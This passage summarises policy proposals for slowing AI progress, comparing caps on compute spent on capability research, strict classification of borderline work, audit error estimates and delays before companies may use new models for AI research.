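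Another reply is to classify doubtful work strictly. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the cap. This makes relabelling harder but discourages borderline safety projects. The longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) estimates that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% for capability research.

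Computing power is also an imperfect measure of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, points out that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using chips more efficiently. Lifland would therefore cap all capability research, including the experiments that find these improvements. Delaying only the large training runs would let improvements pile up and cause a sudden jump when training resumed.

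elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think the best policy would combine a cap with a delay before companies can use new models for AI research. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the delay would have more effect later. In Gan's scenario, however, a delay of that kind on its own makes a catastrophe 16.8 percentage points more likely if safety research achieves nothing, because most of the extra time comes when the models are already at their most dangerous.
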